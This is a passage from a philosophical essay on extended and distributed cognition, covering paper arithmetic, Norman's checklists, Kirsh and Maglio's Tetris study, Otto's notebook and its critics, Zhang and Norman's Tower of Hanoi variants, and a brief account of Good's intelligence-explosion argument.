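# Extended and distributed cognition as a model of tool-upgraded minds

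## What would it mean for a tool to upgrade a mind?

Extended cognition and distributed cognition are two accounts of how human thinking depends on things outside the head. In philosophy, the extended-mind thesis is the claim that objects such as a notebook can be literal parts of a person's thinking or beliefs. Distributed cognition, which developed in cognitive science and anthropology, is the study of how a group of people and their equipment, taken as one system, represents and processes information. Both bear on whether better tools make better minds, and long multiplication shows why that question is harder to answer than it looks.

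Take 47 × 36 on paper, by the usual school method:

```
    47
  × 36
  ----
   282    (47 × 6)
  1410    (47 × 30)
  ----
  1692
```

Seven sixes are 42, so the person writes 2 and carries 4. Four sixes are 24, and adding the carried 4 gives 28, so the first line reads 282. The 3 in 36 stands for thirty, so the next line starts with a 0 on the right. Three sevens are 21, so the person writes 1 and carries 2. Three fours are 12, and adding the carried 2 gives 14, so the second line reads 1,410. Adding the two lines gives 1,692.

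When someone multiplies 47 by 36 on paper, the brain does only a small part of the work. It recalls four entries from the times table, does a few easy additions, and follows the procedure. The largest number it has to produce along the way is 42, and it never multiplies 47 by 36 in one step. The paper does no arithmetic, but it stores 282 while the person works out 1,410, and it holds the carried digits. Its columns also keep track of place value. The 4 in 1,410 sits directly under the first 2 in 282, so the person can add 4 and 2 without thinking about hundreds. Anyone who does the multiplication mentally has to store and align the numbers as well as do the arithmetic.

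The cognitive scientist Edwin Hutchins (1999), in *Cognitive Artifacts*, describes place-value arithmetic as a cycle in which a person writes some structure down, examines it, and then writes more. The notation matters as much as the paper. In *The Power of Representation*, a chapter of *Things That Make Us Smart*, Donald Norman asks the reader to multiply CCCVI by CCXXXVIII, which is possible but very difficult. Written as 306 × 238, the problem is much easier, though it still calls for pencil and paper. Addition, however, is easier in the old Roman style. To add the same two numbers, one pools the symbols, sorts them, and trades five or two of a kind for the next symbol up, which gives DXXXXIIII, or 544. A Roman child could do this without memorising the forty-five single-digit sums that children now have to learn. So even the move to Arabic numerals was an improvement for some tasks and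 not for others.

Paper, numerals and times tables are all cognitive artifacts, which are human-made objects that store, display or transform information to help with a mental task. Hutchins lists a string around the finger, a calendar, a shopping list and a computer. The category has blurry edges, since some writers include memorised proverbs and mnemonics, and Micronesian navigators work out courses between islands from the night sky, which isn't human-made. The central cases are clear, and they all need a user with the right knowledge. A pencil won't help someone work out 47 × 36 if they never learned what 7 × 6 is.

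### Norman's two views of a checklist

Norman argued in a 1991 essay that whether a checklist improves memory depends on the point of view. Suppose a shopkeeper has twenty things to do before locking up, and usually forgets two or three. With a checklist on the wall, she does all twenty. Someone watching from outside sees a system, made up of the shopkeeper and her list, that remembers more than she did alone. Norman called this the system view.

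In what Norman called the personal view, the list changes the shopkeeper's task but leaves her memory as it was. Without the list, she again forgets two or three things. Instead of recalling twenty items, she now has to remember to look at the list, read each item and act on it. She or someone else also has to write the list, which can happen in advance at a quiet time. These tasks are different in kind from recalling the items. Hutchins, crediting the psychologists Michael Cole and Peg Griffin, likewise argues that a person who writes something down and reads it later is using a different set of skills to do a memory task, not amplifying her memory.

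The two views are compatible. The shopkeeper and her list together remember more, even though the shopkeeper herself remembers no more. But the personal view is the better guide to where a tool will fail, because it directs attention to the new task and whether the user can do it.

A game that Norman describes shows clearly how much a task can change while the person stays the same. Two players take turns picking digits from 1 to 9, never reusing one, and the first to hold three digits that sum to 15 wins. Player A has 8, 4 and 5; player B has 2 and 3 and is to move. Most people have to work to see what B should do. If the digits are arranged in a square, with 4 9 2 in the top row, 3 5 7 in the middle and 8 1 6 at the bottom, every row, column and diagonal sums to 15, so the game becomes noughts and crosses. Players can then see at a glance that A is about to complete a diagonal and that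 B must take the 6. The two games are logically identical, but the square replaces arithmetic with visual recognition, which people are good at. Norman adds that the arithmetic version is easier for a computer program, so whether a representation is good depends on who or what is using it.

His medical examples carry more weight because they concern tools that people depend on. In one study, arthritis patients sat with their own pill bottles in front of them and wrote down what they took each day, with no time limit. Their error rate averaged about 14 percent, and was slightly over 30 percent among patients on seven or more doses a day. Drugstores sell compartmented boxes as a remedy, but the boxes moved the difficulty from taking the pills to loading them. One patient in the same study loaded a box with double the recommended dose, and another type of box took more than nine minutes to fill.

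The psychologist Ruth Day made prescriptions easier to follow by rearranging the instructions. An 81-year-old man who still worked full time came home after a mild stroke with six prescriptions listed drug by drug, the way a physician thinks of them. He had trouble remembering which pills to take and which he had already taken. Day rearranged such a list as a grid, with drugs down the side and times of day across the top, so a patient could see what to take at lunch by reading down one column. Norman reports that in her experiments people found the grid easier and interpreted it more accurately. The grid contained the same information as the list, and nobody's memory had improved.

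### Three meanings of "upgrade"

All of these tools upgrade something, but "upgrade" can mean at least three things, and most loose talk about smarter humans switches between these meanings.

A tool can improve a person's unaided ability, meaning what they can do without it. For example, a year of arithmetic on paper may leave a child better at mental arithmetic. A tool can also improve what the person achieves while using it. In *Partners in Cognition*, Salomon, Perkins and Globerson (1991) distinguish effects *with* a technology, which occur while someone is working with it, from effects *of* a technology, which remain when the person works alone. *Novel Constructivist Learning Environments and Novel Technologies* gives the example of a pianist who uses a metronome. Keeping better time while the metronome ticks is an effect with it, and keeping better time after it is switched off is an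 effect of it.

Schools have mostly cared about the second kind of result. In *Person-plus*, Perkins (1993) questioned this emphasis. His example is a student who has made careful, well-organised notes on the events of 1066. Most theories of learning count only what the student carries in the head, which Perkins calls the "person-solo". He suggests counting the student and the notebook together, as the "person-plus", and saying that this pair has learned something, part of which is in the notebook. On his account, learning should be judged by how readily the student can find and use the information, not by whether it is stored inside or outside the head. But he grants that even the best-indexed notebook is not exactly equivalent to facts learned by heart, and that each has its advantages.

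Performance with a tool can also improve while unaided ability declines. Hutchins notes that the skills people use when working with an artifact tend to become highly developed, while the skills it displaces may waste away. Someone who has used a calculator for twenty years may be far better at getting correct totals and somewhat worse at long division. Whether the calculator upgraded that person depends on whether we count performance with the tool or without it.

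In the remaining sense, an upgrade makes an improver better at producing further improvements, and not only at its ordinary tasks. The improver is whatever makes the improvements, and may be a person, a group with its tools, or a machine. Suppose a bookkeeper switches from Roman to Arabic numerals and finishes the accounts in half the time. Her performance with the tool has improved, but if she spends the spare afternoon in the garden, no further improvement follows. If the new numerals instead let her see a better way to lay out the ledger, and the better ledger helps her find the next improvement sooner than she otherwise would have, then the numerals have made her a better improver.

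A person or group can accumulate improvements without getting better at making them. *Distributed Cognition* (Hollan, Hutchins and Kirsh, 2000) describes culture as a process that accumulates partial solutions to common problems, so that nobody has to start from scratch. That is surely right, and the process is hugely important. But an office could add one good form to its filing cabinet every year for a century and still be no quicker at inventing forms. Finding out whether a real person or group has become better at making improvements requires separate tests. The evidence from pill charts does not settle the question because it is about performance with the tool, and the metronome comparison does not address it either.

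### Whose mind, and how big a system?

The extended-mind thesis and distributed cognition share many practitioners, but they differ in scope and in whether they assume a centre. Hutchins (2013) states the difference most clearly, in *The cultural ecosystem of human cognition*. The extended-mind thesis, which dates from 1998, is about one kind of cognition, the thinking that reaches beyond the brain. It assumes a centre, the person whose mind it is, and the typical question is whether a given object belongs to that mind, such as the notebook that Otto, an imaginary man with Alzheimer's disease, uses in place of memory. Distributed cognition is a way of looking at all cognition, from the neurons of one brain to a team of navigators fixing a ship's position, without assuming a centre. Its typical question is what the whole system computes and how the parts do this together. According to Hutchins,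 particular claims about extended minds are hypotheses that evidence could count against, but no experiment could prove or disprove the distributed perspective, because it makes no empirical claims of its own.

Studying a person and a tool as one system is worthwhile only if it reveals things that a narrower view misses. Hollan and colleagues give an example from airline cockpits, where observation of pilots in flight showed that they seldom think of airspeed as a number. They use the layout of the round dial to see at a glance how their actual speed compares with the speeds they want. Designers of newer cockpits replaced the dial with a moving digital tape and unintentionally removed the features that pilots had been using. The Boeing 737-700 later went back to a picture of the old dial on a screen. Someone who studied only the pilot's memory, or only the instrument, could easily have missed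 the problem.

What counts as an upgrade depends on whether we use extended or distributed cognition. If a notebook is part of someone's mind, as extended cognition allows, then improving the notebook improves the mind, and the distinction between unaided ability and performance with the tool starts to look like a division within one person. If the unit is a whole office or laboratory, as in distributed cognition, the group might become better at making improvements even though no member has become cleverer. Neither approach is enough on its own to establish whether this happens.

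### Good's argument for an intelligence explosion

Better improvers deserve special attention because improvement may continue past one round. The main reason to think so is an argument by the statistician I. J. Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines. The result would be an "intelligence explosion", a rapid rise in intelligence in which each generation of intelligent systems builds a more intelligent one. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Vernor Vinge's *Technological Singularity* quotes this argument,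 including the condition. Good also thought it more probable than not that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century, but nobody did.

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) explains the central step in more detail. A machine more intelligent than humans will be better than humans at designing machines, so it can design one more intelligent than the best that humans can design. Since humans designed it, it can design a machine more intelligent than itself, and the same reasoning applies to its successor. Chalmers notes that this assumes that intelligence can be compared across systems, at least to begin with, and that no disaster, deliberate ban or lack of inclination stops the machines from doing what they are capable of.

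The size of each gain matters too. Suppose a workshop makes ten improvements to its tools in a year. If the new tools help only its customers, it makes ten again the next year. If each year's improvements raise the workshop's own output of improvements by a tenth, it makes about 26 in the eleventh year and keeps climbing. If the boost is a tenth the first year, a twentieth the next, and keeps halving, the workshop still gets better at making improvements, but its output levels off at just over twelve a year and there is no explosion.

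Good's reasoning about design does not require the designer to be a machine. A person or a group with better tools might also get better at making tools, and then better again. One large difference is that each new designer in Good's account is more intelligent as a whole, while the bookkeeper's new numerals improve only the part of the system outside her head. Faster multiplication speeds up her next invention only to the extent that slow multiplication was delaying it.

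## When is a tool part of a mind and not just something it uses?

According to the extended-mind thesis, the bookkeeper's numerals and ledger could be part of her mind, though most people would say she only uses them. In *The extended mind* (1998), the standard defence of the thesis, Clark and Chalmers argue first that some of the processing involved in thinking takes place outside the head, and then that some of a person's beliefs are outside it too. Clark went on to defend the thesis against many critics.

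### Three ways to turn a Tetris piece

In the video game Tetris, shapes fall one at a time down a screen, and the player turns and shifts them to fill complete rows. Clark and Chalmers imagine three people judging whether a shape will fit a gap. The first turns the shape in imagination. The second can either do that or press a button that turns the shape on the screen. The third, who lives in the future, has a brain implant that turns the image as fast as the computer does, and can use either the implant or ordinary imagination. Clark and Chalmers think that using the implant is clearly a way of thinking. The button performs the same computation as the implant, so its location seems to be the only possible reason not to count using it as thinking too.

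Tetris players can rotate pieces by pressing a button, and Kirsh and Maglio (1994), in *On Distinguishing Epistemic from Pragmatic Action*, studied how they use it. They recorded the timing of every keystroke during play and tested players' mental rotation separately. They also wrote a program, RoboTetris, that plays as a standard theory of skill would predict. It identifies the piece, works out the best place for it, plans the shortest series of moves, and only then starts to move. An earlier report on the game, *Some Epistemic Benefits of Action*, used data from more than 30 players.

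Players turned the pieces more often than RoboTetris would. A piece with four distinct orientations arrives in a random one, so RoboTetris would turn it 0, 1, 2 or 3 times with equal probability, an average of 1.5. For a piece with two orientations, the average would be 0.5. Players also started turning pieces early, usually about half a second after a piece appeared and occasionally within a tenth of a second, when part of the piece was still off the screen and they could hardly have decided where to put it.

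Even experts kept making extra turns, although correcting a piece that has been turned too far takes one to three more turns, or roughly 75 to 750 milliseconds. This counts against the explanation that players guess early and correct themselves later. Kirsh and Maglio conclude that players often turn a piece to find something out. They call this an epistemic action, meaning a physical action whose main purpose is to make mental work faster, easier or more reliable. They distinguish it from a pragmatic action, which brings the player physically closer to the goal.

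Kirsh and Maglio's best evidence comes from moves in Tetris that make little sense unless players use them to get information. When only the edge of a piece is showing, turning it reveals the rest 150 to 300 ms sooner. Players did this more often when the visible part and its column weren't enough to identify the piece. When the column did identify it, they made no more early turns than usual, although no player interviewed had noticed that pieces start in different columns. In about 1 percent of drops, the player first moved the piece to the side wall and back, which doesn't improve its position but lets the player count columns. Players usually dropped pieces from about 13 to 16 squares up, but after this check they dropped them from 19 or 20. Players are more likely to misjudge the column from a greater height, so they checked when it was most useful.

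The button is also fast. Choosing it takes about 200 ms, and the quarter-turn on the screen takes about 100 ms more. Kirsh and Maglio estimate that the same turn in the head takes 800 to 1,200 ms, which Clark and Chalmers round to 1,000. At the game's top speed a piece falls one square every 100 ms, so it would fall ten of the screen's thirty rows during a mental turn and only three during a turn by button. The estimate for mental rotation is shaky because it comes from a pilot test in which three players judged whether pairs of pieces were identical or mirror images. If it reflects their whole response times, it includes time spent looking at the shapes and pressing a key. The button is probably still faster, and it also saves the player from holding an image in mind. But timings and keystrokes cannot show whether the screen is part of the player's mind, so Clark and Chalmers need a further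 premise to argue that it is.

### The parity principle and reliable coupling

"The Extended Mind" (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) argues that cognitive processes "ain't (all) in the head!" Its premise, now known as the parity principle, is that if a part of the world works as a process we would readily call cognitive if it happened in the head, then that part of the world is part of the cognitive process.

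The implant is the weak point in the Tetris example. Akagi (2009), who defends a modest form of extended cognition, points out that being inside the head can't be enough, since a stone lodged in someone's skull would not be thinking. *There is no Argument that the Mind Extends* makes a similar point about a handheld games console running inside a skull. To be useful, the hidden console would have to cause the player's visual experience of the game, just as a console held in the hand does. The parity principle then applies only for readers who already count the inner console as part of the thinking, and not merely as a cause of it. In *Memento's Revenge*, Clark tries to support counting inner devices this way by imagining Martians born with the fast-rotation machinery, whose rotations he thinks nobody would hesitate to call mental.

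Clark and Chalmers count a resource as part of a person's thinking only if the two form what they call a coupled system, in which each affects the other and both help to steer behaviour. Removing the resource makes the whole system less competent, as removing part of the brain would.

Clark and Chalmers argue that a tool must be reliably coupled to a person to be part of that person's mind. They think such coupling happens mostly inside the skull but can also happen outside it. They take seriously the view that a mind includes only what a person can take anywhere, which would make a pocket calculator an optional extra, and they agree that the brain is a portable package worth studying in its own right. But portability matters because it keeps a resource available when needed, and an engineer who always has a slide rule hanging from his belt can rely on it too. The brain itself is sometimes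 unavailable because of sleep, drink or strong emotion.

### Otto's notebook

Clark and Chalmers use the story of Otto's notebook to argue that beliefs, and not just cognitive processing, can extend outside the head. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. She believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it. Philosophers call a belief "standing" while it is stored and "occurrent" while the person is consciously thinking it. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, hears about the same exhibition, looks up the address in the notebook he always carries, and walks to 53rd Street. Clark and Chalmers say that he too believed the museum was there before he looked it up, because the notebook entry does for him what stored memory does for Inga.

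According to Clark, the most common objection is still that Otto believed only that the address was in his notebook, and formed a new belief about the museum when he looked it up. Clark answers that we could describe Inga the same way, as someone who believes that her memory holds the address and then consults it. Nobody does, because she simply uses her memory. After long practice, Otto simply uses his notebook, so an added belief about the notebook is what the 1998 paper calls "one step too many". If he had written 51st Street by mistake, he would have gone there, and the simplest explanation would be that he believed the museum was on 51st Street.

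That answer depends on how Otto uses the notebook, and it would not work for a tourist who opens a guidebook once. Clark and Chalmers identify four features of Otto's case:

1. He rarely acts without consulting the notebook when the information in it would be relevant.
2. He can get at the information directly and without difficulty.
3. He automatically endorses what he finds there.
4. He consciously endorsed the information in the past, and it is in the notebook because he did.

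Clark and Chalmers doubted that past endorsement should be required, since people might acquire beliefs through subliminal perception or memory tampering. Clark's later version drops past endorsement but still requires automatic endorsement. In his view, a notebook like Otto's meets this requirement, but searching Google on a phone does not, because people don't usually trust search results the way they trust a clear memory. Clark and Chalmers suggest that another person can occasionally qualify, such as a partner in an unusually interdependent couple or a waiter who remembers a regular customer's favourite meals.

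Gertler, in *The Narrow Mind*, sets out the argument about Otto in a form that makes it easier to see where critics can resist. Its main premises are:

- The entries in the notebook play the same part in explaining Otto's behaviour as standing beliefs in his brain.
- Standing beliefs in his brain are mental states.
- Anything that plays the same part as a mental state is itself a mental state.

These premises imply that the entries are mental states of Otto's, and hence that the notebook containing them is part of his mind. The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject at least one premise.

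### Is a coupled thing part of the thinking?

The philosophers Adams and Aizawa argue in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* that a thing can affect a process, even constantly and indispensably, without being part of it. They open with a joke that asks why the pencil thought that 2 + 2 = 4, and answer on Clark's behalf that it was coupled to the mathematician. Shapiro, reviewing their work, points out that a person may be unable to dig a hole without a shovel, but their muscles do not extend into the blade.

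Clark replies that nobody thinks a pencil or a notebook can think by itself. Neither can a single neuron, yet it is part of a system that can. This answers the objection that a pencil can't think, but if helping a system to work were enough for membership, a shovel would be part of the arm. The notebook may be different because its entries guide Otto's reasoning and actions as memories do. So Adams and Aizawa are right that coupling alone doesn't prove that a tool is part of a mind, and the argument also needs the claim that the notebook plays the same part as memory.

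Adams and Aizawa also object that marks on paper have meaning only by convention, whereas brain states have meaning of their own. Clark's counterexample is a person who solves a problem by picturing overlapping circles that stand for sets. The meaning of the overlap is a convention, but the picturing is surely thinking. Clark also quotes Adams and Aizawa admitting that it is unclear how much of a cognitive process must have non-conventional meaning. His argument seems stronger than theirs.

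Adams and Aizawa's other objection is scientific. In *The bounds of cognition* (2001), they allow that thinking could extend beyond the body but hold that nobody has made the case that it does. Biological memory shows regular patterns that psychologists can study, but Adams and Aizawa doubt that interesting laws would cover people using photo albums, Rolodexes, palm pilots and notepads. Clark answers that the processes inside the head are already very mixed, and that research on human-computer interaction studies people and devices together. As Clark says, neither side can settle this without empirical research.

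Another critic, Keith Butler, objects that the brain always has final control over what a person does. Clark replies by applying that test inside the head. If only the frontal lobes had final control, the rest of the brain would not count as part of the mind, and neither would anything the person remembers. That is a good reply, because Butler's test would exclude Inga's memory along with Otto's notebook.

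### Do notebook entries work like memories?

Robert Rupert accepts nearly everything that Clark and Chalmers observe about tools but draws a weaker conclusion. In *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition*, Rupert (2004) distinguishes extended cognition from embedded cognition, the view that thinking depends very heavily, and in unexpected ways, on things outside the body. For instance, someone looking for the only other person in a room can quickly scan for signs of life without forming a detailed inner picture of the room. The room makes the task easier, but that gives us no reason to call the room part of the person's mind.

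Rupert compares this with explaining a historical event. Nobody can fully understand Germany's invasion of Poland without knowing about the German economy in the 1920s, but that economy was not part of the invasion. He argues that if both views explain the evidence equally well, we should keep the one that changes less of what we already believe. This seriously challenges the Tetris example, because everything Kirsh and Maglio found is compatible with a mind inside the head that makes clever use of a button.

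Otto's notebook also lacks some well-known traits of human memory. Wheeler (2011), in *In Search of Clarity about Parity*, goes through several, drawing on Rupert and on Adams and Aizawa:

- People remember pairs of items better when they make up their own link between them.
- Old pairings interfere with learning new ones.
- People recall the beginning and end of a list better than the middle.

None of this has to be true of a list in a notebook, where the middle is as easy to read as the ends. If a tool must work like the brain to be part of a mind, the notebook doesn't qualify.

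Clark replies, in a passage Wheeler quotes, that parity was about giving outside processes an equal opportunity to count as cognitive, never about "the outer performing just like the (human-specific) inner". An alien that, unlike us, recalled the middle of a list as easily as the ends would still be remembering. Wheeler accepts this reading but asks what standard outside processes must meet, if not likeness to the human brain. Clark relies on our rough intuitive sense of what is cognitive, which Wheeler thinks favours processes inside the head. If a protester had stolen the plans for Heathrow's Terminal 5, for example, people might have been outraged or delighted, but not because they thought part of the architect's mind had gone missing.

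Wheeler would prefer a scientific account of what makes something cognitive that doesn't mention where it is, but his article does not supply one. Until someone does, the extended view has a gap and Rupert's caution looks reasonable.

Notebooks also differ from memories in that other people can access them. Kim Sterelny observes that tools exist in a shared space where others may lie or cheat, so people have to keep checking what comes in through the senses. The brain's internal signals are much less exposed to such deception. Clark answers that people often don't check. In experiments on change blindness, viewers miss large alterations to a scene in a film, apparently because they rely on the world to stay the same and don't memorise it. He argues that when people lower their guard in this way, an external channel works much like an internal one. Clark says that if Otto discovered someone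 was altering his notebook and began double-checking it, the notebook would stop being part of his mind.

### Is playing the right part enough?

The premise that anything playing the same part as a mental state is itself mental comes from functionalism, the view that what makes something a belief or a pain is what it does, whatever it is made of. Functionalism is popular partly because it allows for Martians with minds like ours and very different bodies. According to Akagi, the philosopher Mark Sprevak argues that a description of belief loose enough to include Martians will cover more than Otto's case. The contents of library books would count as beliefs of anyone in the library, and anyone who owned a graphing calculator would know integral calculus. Sprevak finds this ridiculous and takes it as a reason to reject both functionalism and the extended mind.

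The conditions on Otto's notebook would exclude most library books from a visitor's mind, since the visitor has not read them and does not consult them before acting. But Clark and Chalmers offered the conditions as features of one clear case and did not derive them from a theory. Akagi calls them ad hoc, which seems fair. He answers Sprevak by separating processing from belief, so that a computation can run partly on a screen without the screen holding anybody's beliefs.

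*Functionalist Interrelations among Human Psychological States Inter Se, Ditto for Martians* offers functionalists a different reply. They can say that a human belief must be connected in the right way to other human states, such as consciousness and deliberate judgment, and that Martians have their own set of connected states. Library books are then not beliefs for anyone. But Otto's entries may not be beliefs either, so this defense of functionalism doesn't support Clark and Chalmers's example.

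Gertler illustrates the same weakness with a woman called Elsa, who has handed over control of her thoughts to a demon she wrongly took to be virtuous. The demon is always present, it gives her beliefs without any effort from her, and she can't help accepting them. She also agreed to the arrangement in advance. On a generous reading, the demon therefore meets all the conditions the notebook meets. But when Elsa wonders whether something outside her is controlling her thoughts, it would be very odd to tell her that the demon is part of her own mind. Clark and Chalmers could accept that conclusion. They could also reply that agreeing to whatever a demon may supply is not the same as endorsing a particular address and writing it down, but that reply would rely on the condition they were least sure of.

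### Are stored beliefs part of the mind at all?

Gertler's own, more drastic solution is to accept that the entries in Otto's notebook and Inga's stored memories have the same status, and to conclude that strictly speaking neither belongs to the mind. In her view, only occurrent states belong to it, such as the thought Otto has when he reads the address. Stored beliefs are mental only in a derivative sense, because they can give rise to conscious ones.

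She argues that the notebook affects what Otto does only through what he consciously comes to believe. If he misread 51st Street as 53rd, he would walk to 53rd. She also imagines a twin brother, Ingo, who shares Otto's notebook and trusts it just as much. On the extended view, the twins have some of the very same beliefs, and Otto has no special access to his own. In reply to a similar worry, Clark says that private access may be just an accident of how human memory works, and that if science found a way for someone else to tap into a person's memories, they would still be that person's memories.

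Clark and Chalmers anticipated a view like Gertler's and thought it would reduce the self to a "mere bundle of occurrent states", with nothing to hold it together over time. Gertler compares the bundle to the cars made by one factory. The cars belong together because they have a common origin, and the factory doesn't have to be one of them. This may explain how the self persists, but the view has an awkward result for anyone interested in better minds. A child who learns the times tables by heart adds nothing to her mind in the strict sense, except while she is reciting them.

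*There is no Argument that the Mind Extends* turns Gertler's conclusion into a challenge to the parity principle itself by reversing the principle. If we would refuse to call a process cognitive when it happens outside the head, then it isn't cognitive inside the head either. We don't ordinarily think of written records as mental, so stored memories are not mental. Both versions of the principle disregard the boundary of the skull, but they give opposite answers about Otto. A reader can't choose between them without already having a view about whether minds extend, so Clark and Chalmers have assumed what they set out to prove.

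The charge is a good one, but it doesn't defeat the whole argument. Under either principle, if Otto's entries and Inga's stored memories play the same part, then either both belong to the mind or neither does. Most people want to count Inga's memory and leave out Otto's notebook. They can, but they need a reason other than location, and Rupert's list of differences is the most promising source of one. Clark and Chalmers have therefore established only that if stored memories belong to the mind, so does anything outside the head that does the same job.

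### Why a useful tool has to differ from the brain

A tool that only matched the brain would upgrade nothing, so resemblance to the brain, which the argument has relied on so far, is a strange way to think about upgrades. Suppose Inga had a notebook that held exactly what she remembers, took as long to consult as her memory, and contained the same errors. She could do nothing with it that she couldn't do already. Otto would benefit, because the notebook would replace an ability he has lost, but it would only bring him level with Inga. Similarly, if the Tetris button took 1,000 ms, hardly anyone would bother to press it. The button is worth using because it is about 700 ms faster than the brain and takes less effort.

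*The Extended Mind* (Menary, 2010) collects papers from both sides of the dispute, including Clark's replies and the joke about the pencil. Menary and the philosopher John Sutton prefer to start from complementarity, the view that tools extend thinking by doing what the brain does badly or cannot do. On this view, what matters is how well the tool and the brain work together, and the tool doesn't have to resemble anything in the head.

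The original paper contains traces of this idea, alongside parity. Clark and Chalmers write that language is "not a mirror of our inner states but a complement to them", and that children's brains develop to fit the words and tools around them. A longer draft, *The Extended Mind*, compares this to how fish swim. Fish are extremely efficient swimmers partly because they use swirls and eddies in the water, including some they make with their own tails. A fish gains something by using an eddy because an eddy is nothing like a muscle.

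In terms of complementarity, the differences that Rupert cites against calling Otto's notebook memory are also the main reasons for keeping one. The traits of human memory that the notebook lacks are mostly weaknesses. For example, people write lists because they forget the items in the middle. Clark grants that notebook entries don't shift and merge as memories do. In his example, a clever experimenter could distort a witness's memory of the colour of a car in an accident. A written note would be immune to that trick, though not to every trick.

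The user of a tool that differs from the brain also has to do something new, as Norman's personal view of the checklist showed. Sterelny makes the stronger claim that what he calls epistemic artefacts, such as diaries, compasses and sextants, increase the load on the brain, because people need richer ways of representing the world to use them. In his account, using tools drove the growth of these inner abilities over human evolution, and the abilities in turn allowed people to use more tools. An estimate of how much a tool upgrades someone has to account for this extra work.

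Complementarity is clearly better than resemblance at explaining what makes tools valuable, but it does not by itself show that tools are parts of minds. A shovel complements an arm, for example, but is not part of a mind. Rupert could accept every example in this part of the debate and still say that the brain is using something unlike itself. Giving up on resemblance also makes it harder to say why a tool unlike the brain belongs to the mind, because resemblance of role was what distinguished the notebook from the shovel.

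### How much depends on where the mind stops

Two people could watch Otto for a month and disagree about whether his notebook is part of his mind or just a tool. Both would expect him to find the museum with the notebook, get lost without it, and go to the wrong street if an entry were wrong. It is hard to think of an errand on which their predictions would differ. Rupert says much the same about cognitive science more broadly, arguing that the extended view offers, at best, a new interpretation of results that a more conservative view can already explain.

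Suppose a toolmaker finds one worthwhile improvement to her tools every ten days. After she starts keeping a notebook of failed designs, she finds one every eight days, a rate a quarter higher. We can say that she has become a better improver, or that she and her notebook together make a better improver than she was alone. The choice of description doesn't change the rate or the chance that it will rise again.

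Critics of the extended mind can accept that tools greatly affect thought. Wilson (2013) notes that those who think cognition occurs only in the head allow that outside things can influence it in deep and important ways. Wheeler, who supports the extended mind, thinks this kind of dependence has been established many times over, but that the step from there to an extended mind still needs defending. Sterelny denies that people and their tools merge into one cognitive system, yet by Clark's account he thinks tools have "turbo-charged" human thought.

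Whether a tool is part of a mind matters for some things. If the notebook is part of Otto, then an examiner who takes it away is testing a damaged Otto, not his unaided ability. Stealing it might also be closer to assault than to theft. Clark and Chalmers say that interfering with someone's surroundings could in some cases have the same moral significance as interfering with their person. The boundary may also affect what scientists choose to study, although embedded cognition already gives them good reason to watch people work with their tools.

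Clark and Chalmers's conditions are useful even to someone who rejects their conclusion, because most of them help predict how much a tool will contribute. A notebook left at home is no help, and neither is one that takes ten minutes to search. The exception is automatic endorsement. If an engineer trusts her instrument completely, it is a better candidate for being part of her mind, since Clark thinks suspicion keeps a thing outside the mind. But she will probably catch more errors if she checks its readings against a second instrument. So it is risky to assume that a tool upgrades a mind because it is part of it.

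## Does a tool improve the person, or only what the person can do with it?

A written list changes the process of remembering by replacing some of it with writing and reading. Hutchins makes this point in *Cognitive Artifacts*, drawing on "Cultural amplifiers reconsidered", a 1980 paper in which Cole and Griffin criticized the description of tools as amplifiers of the mind. Tools look like amplifiers, Hutchins says, if we look only at the product. Viewed that way, a calculator seems to do for arithmetic what a loudspeaker does for a voice.

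Hutchins mentions a researcher named Beach who went to bartending school and learned to keep track of an order by setting out the glasses. Their shapes and positions on the bar stand for the drinks. A bartender who does this needs to know which glass goes with which drink, but has less need to remember what the customer said.

Whether we say a tool amplifies a person's skills or changes which ones she uses matters because the two accounts predict different things once the tool is gone. Using a loudspeaker doesn't change how loudly a person can talk without it. But a tool that changes which skills a person uses also changes which ones she practises. Hutchins remarks that displaced skills may waste away, though he cites no experiments to support this. If he is right, what a person can do without the tool depends on which parts of the work she did while using it.

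### The same puzzle with oranges, rings and coffee

In *Representations in Distributed Cognitive Tasks*, Zhang and Norman (1994) showed how much people's success can change when only the objects in front of them change. They used a version of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves three objects of different sizes among three places. The rules were:

1. Move one object at a time.
2. Put an object only where it will be the largest.
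3. Take only the largest object from a place.

Players imagined working in a restaurant where the waitress had to follow these rules. In one version, the objects were oranges on plates. Oranges don't physically enforce any of the rules, so players had to remember all three. Another version used rings on poles. The largest ring was always on top, so players couldn't take a smaller one first and had to remember only two rules. The last version used stacked cups full of coffee. A large cup can stand on a smaller one, but placing a small cup on a larger one would spill the coffee, so players had to remember only to move one cup at a time.

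Eighteen students played all three versions in random order. To show that they knew the rules, they had to recite them twice without a mistake before each game. They solved the coffee version faster than the oranges version, with fewer moves and fewer errors. The rings version fell in between, although its difference from the coffee version could have been due to chance. All the errors broke rules that the students had to remember, not rules that the objects enforced.

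Nobody can pull the bottom ring off a pole while other rings are above it, but a student could easily have spilled the coffee. The cups enforced a rule only because the students knew that a waitress shouldn't spill drinks on customers, so even here the tool relied on the user's knowledge.

The cups also affected how students approached the puzzle. Once the smallest or the middle object is in its final place, the puzzle can be finished in three more moves, and students did so in 52 of the 54 games. With the cups, they put the smallest object in place first in 16 of 18 games, compared with 11 for the oranges and 10 for the rings. Zhang and Norman suggest that the cups drew students' attention to this strategy, and that having fewer rules to remember left them more room to plan.

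Two companion experiments, with 24 students each, support the point about planning. Zhang and Norman varied the number of rules from one to four and adjusted the results for the length of the shortest solution. When the objects enforced all but one of the rules, more rules generally made the puzzle harder. When students had to remember every rule, three rules were at least as hard as four. Zhang and Norman argue that students with three or four rules in mind could hardly plan, so they mostly followed whatever moves the rules allowed, and a fourth rule helped by leaving fewer wrong moves.

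These results fit Cole and Griffin's criticism well. The coffee cups let people do part of a memory task by looking and by knowing how coffee behaves, but did not enlarge anyone's memory. However, Zhang and Norman compared versions of a puzzle, not people before and after using a tool. To find out whether a tool improves its user, researchers have to test the user again without it.

### Facts that people expect to look up

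Cognitive offloading means handing part of a mental task to something outside the head, such as a reminder or a web search. The best-known experiments on offloading to computers are from a 2011 paper by Sparrow, Liu and Wegner. Their main finding, as summarised in Adhikari's essay *Doom Researching* (2026), is that when people expect to have access to information later, they may remember where to find it better than they remember the information itself.

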